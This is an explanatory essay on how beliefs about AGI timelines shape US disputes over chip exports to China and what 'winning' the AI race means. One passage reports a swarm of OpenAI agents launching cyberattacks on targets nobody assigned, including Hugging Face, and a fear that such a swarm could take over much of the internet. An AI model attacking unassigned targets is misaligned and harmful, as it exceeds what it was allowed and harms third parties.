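# How beliefs about when AGI will arrive divide US factions over what winning the AI race means

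## What do the US factions mean by winning the AI race?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians and executives commonly call their rivalry a race. Republicans, Democrats, AI companies and chipmakers all say that the United States must win, but they disagree about what winning means. Much of chip policy depends on the answer. Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A government that wants to build the most powerful AI first has reason to block these sales, but it may have reason to allow them if its goal is for the world to run on American products. The factions may disagree because they expect AI to match human abilities at very different dates.

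Speakers gave both answers on the same afternoon in September 2025, at a conference in Washington held by the news outlet Axios. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said the United States was racing to get most of the world to use the American AI "stack", meaning the chips, the models that run on them, and the applications that people use. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had spoken earlier. He called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported. He thought the lead in chips might be the only advantage the United States still had.

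Krishnan was giving a market-share definition of winning: the United States wins when most of the world uses American chips, models and applications. Amodei's remark points to a frontier definition, on which the United States wins by reaching the most powerful AI first and keeping its rivals behind. (The "frontier" is the field's word for the most capable models at a given moment.)

Amodei's words need more interpretation than Krishnan's because they concern a policy and don't state the goal. Amodei also argued that chip sales defeat the purpose of Krishnan's market-share strategy, because American chips, even older ones, help Chinese companies improve their models, which then take users away from American ones. Krishnan replied that American exports slow the progress of Huawei, the Chinese company that makes competing chips, by taking revenue from it. Two people can therefore define winning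 the same way and still disagree about chip sales, so a person's view on exports is, by itself, weak evidence of which definition they hold.

Market share is also hard to measure. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens (small pieces of text) that each country's technology processes. Nobody outside China has a good count of China's total, and Axios called the metric aspirational.

### AGI, compute and export controls

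Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank, defines it in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* as AI that improves itself, surpasses human cognitive power and can carry out real knowledge work. His definition is more demanding than the usual one and comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks.

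How much it matters to build AGI first depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI improves itself, the first country to build it may keep extending its lead. If AGI only does the work of a competent employee, a rival that arrives six months later may have lost little. Froman is unsure that six months would matter, and asks what could happen in that time to put the winner in a categorically different position.

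An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A useful timeline attaches probabilities to dates, such as "a 50% chance by 2030", because a word like "soon" doesn't commit the speaker to anything. People with the AGI-soon view think AGI, or something equally transformative, is likely within a few years. People with the normal-technology view think AI will change economies and the balance of power gradually, through adoption, as electricity and the internet did. They may still expect the eventual effects to be very large.

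Both camps argue about chips because AI requires huge numbers of them, both to train models and to run them. To train a model, a company runs vast amounts of data through it on thousands of chips and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model also takes chips because every answer requires new calculations with the weights, so more users or longer tasks require more chips. "Compute" means the computing power used for both training and running models.

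One shipment of chips can therefore matter under either definition. A Chinese company could use it to train a model that rivals the best American ones, or install it in a data centre abroad and compete for the customers of American cloud companies. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at CFR, raised both possibilities in December 2025 at the briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He considered China equal to or ahead of the United States in data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications. He saw hardware as the large American advantage, which is close to what Amodei had said at the summit.

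A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called "open-weight". The companies with the most capable American models mostly keep their weights secret.

An export control is a legal limit on what companies may sell abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. A control often requires the exporter to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, rather than banning the sale outright. BIS can presume that it will refuse applications, or it can judge each one separately. It can open a market by switching from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, without removing any product from the control list.

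### Who is arguing

Several people in this dispute have changed posts. In September 2025, Krishnan worked under David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", whose advice on how to treat American technology companies was "let them cook". Lisa Su spoke at the same summit as chief executive of AMD, an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are at the centre of the dispute.

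Republican Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and Elizabeth Warren is its senior Democrat. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, is the main sponsor of the chip bill that has come closest to passing.

Few of these people hold one definition and fully reject the other. Su told the Axios audience that the government should control AMD's most advanced chips and that getting an American stack "out into the world" was a good thing. McGuire, who opposed the chip sales of December 2025, said he fully shared the aim of making American technology dominant worldwide, but he disputed what counts as the American stack. To him, it means American chips in American clouds running American models. He thinks an Nvidia chip in a Chinese cloud running a Chinese model does little for that stack and may help a competitor. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican,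 described the stakes differently, telling the summit that the winning nation's values will dominate AI.

The two definitions are also incomplete. Jessica Brandt, another CFR fellow, counted three competitions under way at once: to reach the frontier, to build AI into military and intelligence systems, and to build it into the wider economy. A country could do well at the last without exporting anything, and Froman suspects China is competing in that one. By his figures, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. Beijing plans to use AI throughout its industry by 2035. Adoption at home and market share abroad are separate goals, though they often appear together in American speeches. Only market share abroad gives a direct reason to sell chips to other countries.

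### Chip policy from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, under President Biden, and tightened them a year later. The 2023 package put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, chip factories that use American technology then needed a licence to send chips to those companies. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. That requirement still applies, and BIS (2026) reaffirmed it in guidance dated 31 May.

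In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the diffusion rule), which extended licensing for advanced chips to much of the world. It also put the first controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes a decision not to enforce the rule's new requirements, and BIS guidance from May 2026 still referred to a policy of non-enforcement. The rule was therefore dormant at that point, though people often describe it as repealed.

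The next dispute concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Axios noted similar plans for AMD. The fee fit poorly with the market-share argument, since it took money from the companies whose growth was supposed to win the race. By the September summit, Beijing had told its own technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and a larger decision soon overtook the H20 arrangement.

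In early December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was the best chip of the generation before Blackwell, and Trump kept the Blackwell chips out of China. McGuire estimated that the H200 had six times the performance of the best chip then available in China and nine times the export-control limit. He did not expect a comparable Chinese chip to be in real use before 2028.

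BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by moving H200 applications to case-by-case review, with conditions. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume that American customers bought. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter had to confirm that no banned user would get access, even remotely or after the sale, and the Chinese buyer had to vet its own customers. The government's share rose to 25%, collected as a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, so those bound for China first enter the United States, where the tariff is due. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* treats the rule and the tariff as a single arrangement.

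Accounts differ on whether China had asked for this. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated and that Huang had lobbied for over several months. Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, said at the December 2025 briefing that the United States made the decision unilaterally, weeks after Trump met President Xi Jinping, and got nothing in return. Beijing's later behavior fits Doshi's account better, because it did not act like a government that had bargained for the chips.

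Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in total. Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, and a US trade official had said in July that very few had gone through. On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason. Reuters had reported earlier that month that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The September and November reports may both be right, because a chip that Nvidia records as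 sold to China has not necessarily reached a mainland data centre. In early December 2026 Nvidia was making no H200 sales to China, although Washington still allowed them case by case.

The administration was meanwhile closing another route to American chips. A Chinese company can rent time on them in a third country without importing anything. In a release of 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule to bring such remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The release uses the vocabulary of both definitions of winning. It commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips.

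Congress has been trying to write stricter limits into law. Its vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century and to which members therefore like to attach other measures. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to strip a chip measure called the Gain AI Act from the bill. Banks tried again with the AI Overwatch Act and got it into the Senate's version in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Huang's resignation in November gave the effort new momentum. On 3 December Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the final package. His was the last approval that the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who describes the bills as follows:

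- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 would presumably fall into this last group.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad.
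- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

None of the three measures was law on 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had yet to release the defence bill's final text, both chambers still had to vote on it, and Trump still had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected Trump to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending. In the same piece, Brendan Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He runs The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group with a stake in the result.

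Huang testified before Scott's committee on 3 December, the day Scott backed the three bills. "The race is not simply about market share," Scott said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott spoke of a race "to control machine intelligence" and of American dominance for generations. Huang drew on both definitions in his written testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wrote that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which is the market-share position. He also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which a supporter of the frontier definition could accept. When Scott questioned him, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China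 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### The hypothesis

The explanation being tested is that people choose between the two definitions of winning according to when they expect AGI. On this account, someone who expects AGI within a few years will tend to see it as a finish line, define winning as crossing it first, and want to deny China the chips to get there. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades will see no finish line, measure winning by users and customers, and want American companies to sell.

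If this is right, a person's AGI timeline should predict their views on chip exports better than their party or employer does, and people who change their minds about AGI should tend to change their minds about exports too. It would count against this explanation if many people who confidently expect AGI soon favoured selling chips to China, or if many sceptics wanted to cut China off. Scott is already hard to classify, because he rejected market share as the full measure of the race but gave no estimate in his opening statement of when AGI might arrive.

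## Why do people who expect AGI soon want to deny China chips?

People who expect AGI within a few years often think that the country that builds it first may stay ahead for good, and that chips could decide which country that is. Dario Amodei has made this case at length in essays since January 2025, and Anthropic has put it to Congress. The argument runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI is a few years away.
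2. AI then speeds up AI research, so a small lead compounds into a large one.
3. Compute is the input that China lacks. It already has the engineers, the electricity and the data.
4. China cannot replace American chips with its own before transformative AI arrives.
5. Chips sold to China now may therefore decide the outcome.

Two of these premises concern when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will arrive before China can make enough good chips of its own. The compute premise describes the present. The compounding premise describes what happens once AI does much of the research, whenever that is, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept it.

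A short timeline still makes the rest of the argument easier to believe, because China has less time to build a chip industry if AGI arrives in 2028 than in 2040. But the conclusion may not follow even if every premise is true.

Much of this argument reached Washington in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers might then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. With progress that fast, he thought, even a few months' lead could be decisive in war. But he put less weight on chips than Amodei later did. He thought China could make adequate chips and might build power stations faster than the United States, so he worried more that it would steal model weights and research secrets.

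In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund the programme and to let the government sign long contracts with AI and data-centre companies. A government can use such a programme to speed up the United States without also denying chips to slow down China, and vice versa.

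### How soon, and how sure

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for something more capable than most definitions of AGI require. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

His dates have moved. With Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, he wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel winners by 2027. Later that month Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, thought 2026 or 2027 most likely for AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything. A year on, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away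 but might be considerably further off. He saw a very strong chance that it would come within the next few years. By June 2026 he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", as Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put it. (Scaling laws are the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers add compute and data.)

Over about eighteen months, the expected arrival of AGI slipped by roughly a year. One such delay barely weakens the argument for denying China chips if Chinese chipmakers need many more years to catch up. Several would weaken it more, because each gives those chipmakers more time.

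The argument for denying China chips doesn't require certainty that AGI will arrive soon. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In September 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said he still expected transformative capabilities within three years, and that even someone who put the odds at 60% or 70% should prepare for them. He accepted that controls would do some collateral damage, since most of the chips have commercial uses, but said the government should take more risk if it thinks the capabilities could be transformative. The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which denial seems worthwhile, so a person's position on chips may depend as much on what they think AGI would do as on when they expect it.

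### How a small lead could grow

An AI company can use its current model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the next model is better at this work, the one after that arrives sooner. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that the company might be one or two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next by itself. The country that gets there first could pull away, and he wanted to be sure it was not an authoritarian one. This expectation is older than the chip dispute. In an early pitch to investors, quoted in the policy journal American Affairs, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

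The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

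The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an overall interval of about 1.3 to 3. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

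Outsiders can't check much of this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, a concern one would expect from a company that believes leads compound.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That extrapolation requires the speed of research to keep doubling, rather than double once.

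So there is now decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at one company. That falls short of showing that a lead over China compounds, which depends on whether Chinese companies speed up as well. Suppose a Chinese company reaches every level of capability six months after an American one:

- If both companies double their pace and the delay stays at six months, the American company is ahead by what used to be a year of progress.
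- If only the American company doubles its pace, its lead grows by another year of old-style progress every year.
- If the Chinese company gets the benefit of the American models, by using them in its own research or copying their outputs, the delay itself could shrink.

Froman's doubt about a six-month lead is weaker in the first case, since such a lead matters more when progress is faster. But METR studied an American company, not a Chinese one, so its results can't show which case is true. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies use American models to speed up their research, which resembles the third case.

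### Why chips, and why now

Talent and ideas matter too, but the US government has few ways to withhold them. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips, and to the tools for making them, was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" matters because denying chips could be the best policy available even if engineers mattered more than chips. Washington can stop chip shipments far more easily than it can stop Chinese universities from training engineers.

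The premise that leading in AI requires large amounts of compute faced its first big public test in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek said the earlier model that R1 was built on had cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. If a Chinese company could nearly match American models so cheaply, perhaps chips mattered less than Washington thought, and the export controls had failed.

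Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not. He argued that the cost of training a model of any given quality had been falling by perhaps a factor of four each year. DeepSeek's base model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so a large drop in cost fit the trend. Total spending still keeps rising, he wrote, because companies put the savings into smarter models, which are worth so much more. He expected powerful AI to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

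DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some bought legally before the rules tightened and some probably smuggled. Amodei didn't think the controls were ever meant to stop quantities that small. He argued that it's possible to hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but not a hundred billion.

He therefore described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. If China gets millions of chips, both countries will have powerful AI, and China might direct more of its talent and industry to military uses and take the lead overall. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last. He stressed that he wanted to keep China from military dominance, and that its people should share in the medical and economic benefits of AI. He didn't explain how a government could withhold the chips and still share the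 benefits.

China's chip shortage is well documented. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put the US advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold in 2025. The shortage's effect on Chinese models is less clear. In May 2026, three and a half years after the first controls, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the best American models only "at least several months" ahead, which is not obviously more than the seven to ten months that Amodei saw with DeepSeek.

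Anthropic attributes the narrow gap between US and Chinese models to leaks in the export controls. It says Chinese companies smuggle chips or rent them in Southeast Asia, and also use distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This may well be right, but it lets supporters of controls count either outcome in their favor, since a narrow gap is evidence for tighter controls and a wide gap would have been evidence that controls work. The explanation can still be tested. If Washington closes the leaks and Chinese models stay only a few months behind, compute matters less than the argument assumes.

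#### The window

The usual objection to denial is that it pushes China to build its own chip industry. Chhabra concedes most of this. In his account, Beijing decided that depending on American technology was too risky when the first Trump administration acted against two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei. In one industry after another, China has bought a product until it could make it, then pushed out the foreign supplier and competed abroad. He sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping this, whatever Washington sells, but he is concerned about the period before China can make the chips it needs.

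Anthropic was more confident in May 2026, and found little evidence that Chinese chips would challenge American leadership. It cited an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The two statements are compatible if China succeeds eventually but not by 2028. But the case for denial then depends on the timeline, because if China will eventually make good chips regardless, controls only delay it by a few years, which matters most to people who think those years are decisive.

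For the same reason, this camp objects even to selling older chips, such as the H200. Chhabra notes that the practice of letting rivals buy technology two generations old spread after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no rival planning to fight it. He would return to the Cold War rule of keeping as large a lead as possible.

Amodei attacked the H200 decision in a Bloomberg interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "I think this is crazy," he said, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging about it, according to PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'*. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted that Nvidia is a major investor in his company.

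The essay he published that month expands on this argument and criticizes the definition of winning as market share. He wrote that officials who say America wins by spreading its technology around the world are like someone who sells the weapons and boasts that Boeing made the casings. He argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

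The comparison makes sense only to someone who already accepts its premises. A warhead is a finished weapon, while a chip is a component with thousands of ordinary uses, and a buyer would need a great many chips and years of research to produce anything resembling Amodei's country of geniuses. A large sale of chips starts to look like a transfer of strategic weapons if powerful AI is near and a lead in it compounds, but it looks more like a sale of generators if AI spreads as electricity did. People who reject the comparison usually reject one of those premises, and arguing about North Korea won't settle that disagreement.

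### Denying China while selling to others

Most people who want to deny China chips also want the United States to sell AI to other countries. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, and its paper describes two scenarios for that year.

In the good scenario, Washington has stopped the leaks and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has no equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell to a small group of autocracies. In the bad scenario, Washington has left the leaks open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has deployed them faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres throughout poorer countries.

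In the bad scenario, Chinese companies can sell their own older chips abroad because American chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, meet part of the demand at home. If that is right, an Nvidia sale in China helps Huawei compete with Nvidia in Brazil or Indonesia, an objection Krishnan's side has to answer. Krishnan could also be right that such sales reduce Huawei's revenue. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips Huawei can make, since a company that already sells everything it produces loses little to a competitor.

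Supply also limits American exports. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains that chipmakers hesitate to build new factories because they remember past gluts (CNAS 2026), and TSMC says its own output is the bottleneck. While chips are scarce, a chip sold in China may be one that an American or allied customer did not get.

Anthropic asks the government to close the routes through which China gets chips and chipmaking tools, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It praises the Trump administration's programme for selling the American AI stack abroad. It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster at home, because it thinks a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better.

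The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, partly because better models win customers, so it expects market share, which it also values, to follow from having the most capable models. Anthropic disagrees with the administration only about selling chips to China, one of the largest customers.

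### Does racing leave less time for safety?

Some people who also expect AGI soon object that denying China chips might make the race deadlier. If both countries think the first to build AGI wins, both have a reason to skip tests and release models that they don't fully understand or control.

Anthropic agrees that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, but it proposes a bigger lead as the remedy. A company two years ahead can survive a delay that would ruin one two months ahead. Aschenbrenner had made the same point in 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the lead a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. At the time, he thought stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry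 on, and that even a slight slowdown was possible only if those countries were denied chips.

By September Amodei wanted to go further, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned to them, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

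His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

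Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should advance, but he still supported restricting China's access to chips. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause and described the last step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

The size of the lead limits this reply, because if China doesn't slow down, the United States can give up at most as many months as it is ahead before China catches up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. That is about the same as the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028, but much longer than a lead of several months. Until the lead widens, a slowdown that long requires China to slow down too. Anthropic says Beijing will engage more productively when the United States is far ahead.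 That may be right, since a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. But Beijing might equally suspect that the United States wants to lock in its lead, especially if Washington is also withholding chips.

A lead over China also doesn't by itself slow the race among American companies, which may use the lead to try to beat each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and notes that the man proposing a slowdown runs the company currently in front. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed the September proposal, which doesn't bind them to anything.

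Anthropic has since accepted some short delays of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company with a lead of several months could take delays of this size and stay ahead, but if it had to wait 90 days for every new model, it would lose that lead after a few releases.

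## Why do people who see AI as a normal technology want market share?

A country that leads in AI by a few months gains little if its rivals always catch up. People who expect rivals to keep catching up look for an advantage that lasts longer, and many of them think winning customers provides one.

They argue that if no AI company gets far ahead, several will sell models of about the same quality, and competition will push prices down. A country would then get more power from using AI well in its factories, hospitals and armed forces than from owning the best model. The remaining competition is over whose chips and software everyone uses. Programmers who have learned to write for one company's chips are slow to switch to another's, partly because so many other programmers have published tools for the chips they already know. The chipmaker also spends its revenue on designing better chips,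 which bring in more customers. On this view, exporting chips builds a lasting advantage, while banning exports sends customers, programmers and revenue to a competitor, which in China is Huawei.

Only the first part of this argument concerns the future of AI. The claims about programmers and revenue are about the chip business, and whether they are true doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might think that customers switch chips easily, and would then have little reason to care whose chips they use now.

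The argument for market share came late to the debate over chips for China. When the administration sought public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China the leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By May, Huang was arguing in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that export controls put America's long-term control of the technology at risk. In August, David Sacks described AI progress in a way that fit the case for exports.

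### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" about AI had been wrong. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his post under the title *David Sacks is correct*. He said the doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others far behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, and called the situation "Goldilocks".

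Sacks observed that the leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. If the models stay that close, buyers can choose among them on price, convenience and trust, and a government learns more from counting buyers than from comparing scores.

He also noted that companies kept leapfrogging each other, which he thought shouldn't be possible in a rapid takeoff. When the lead changes every few months, having it on a given day doesn't decide the race, whereas a large share of the world's users might last for years.

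He also wrote that models were specialising in coding, mathematics or personality, and that no single model was becoming all-knowing. If different models lead at different things, the race has no single finish line and looks more like an ordinary industry, where companies each win a share of the customers.

The rest of the post is more relevant to sales abroad. Sacks estimated that open-source models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, a trade-off that many customers would accept. He said China had gone "all-in" on such models, and he wanted more American companies to compete with them. He expected specialised applications to capture much of the value. People still had to give models goals and context and check their output, so a business would gain from AI only by building it into its existing work.

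Yet Sacks never mentioned market share or chip exports. He argued against the main reason for the frontier definition, which is that nobody could catch the leader, but he did not say what should replace that definition.

Sacks's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He described five American companies leapfrogging one another, which they could do while all staying ahead of every Chinese company. People like Amodei expect a lead to compound once AI does much of the research, and in January 2026 Amodei still put that stage one or two years away, so both he and Sacks would have predicted similar test scores in August 2025. Sacks himself acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

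Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* cautioned that Google came to dominate search after the industry had already seemed settled. That history supports Sacks's doubts about a runaway leader, but it also counts against the market-share argument, because the earlier search engines didn't keep their users.

### What would count as market share?

Krishnan considered the stack a matter of both economic dominance and national security, and he wanted one metric for it. But the stack has several layers, and the result can depend on which one is counted. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, and its doctors use the model through an Indonesian company's app. The hospital would count towards the US share of chips and the Chinese share of models, but its use of the app would count towards neither country's share.

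Nvidia publishes its sales, so chips are the easiest of these to count. But the total includes chips that nobody is using, such as the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were sitting in Hong Kong. It also counts an old chip the same as a new one that does many times the work. And it counts a chip as American even if the chip runs only Chinese models, which is a version of McGuire's objection to the sales.

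Counting tokens, as Krishnan suggested, comes closer to measuring use. But a model that reasons at length before it answers processes far more tokens than one that answers at once, so a wasteful model can look more popular than an efficient one. Different models also split text into tokens of different sizes. Worse, anyone can run an open-weight model on a private machine without reporting it, so the count would tend to miss the kind of model China has bet on most heavily.

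Counting users has different faults. It gives a student who asks one question a week the same weight as an engineer who runs AI agents all day, and it can miss software that calls a model automatically, because that software may have no user.

An official could call the same chip sale a success or a failure, depending on whether they measure market share in chips or tokens. For example, if Alibaba bought a large number of Nvidia chips and used them to win customers for its own models, America's share of chips would rise while its share of tokens fell.

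### The export programme

The market-share definition became official policy on 23 July 2025. In its AI Action Plan that day, the White House asked the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk. President Trump also signed Executive Order 14320 that day. The order was meant to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop.

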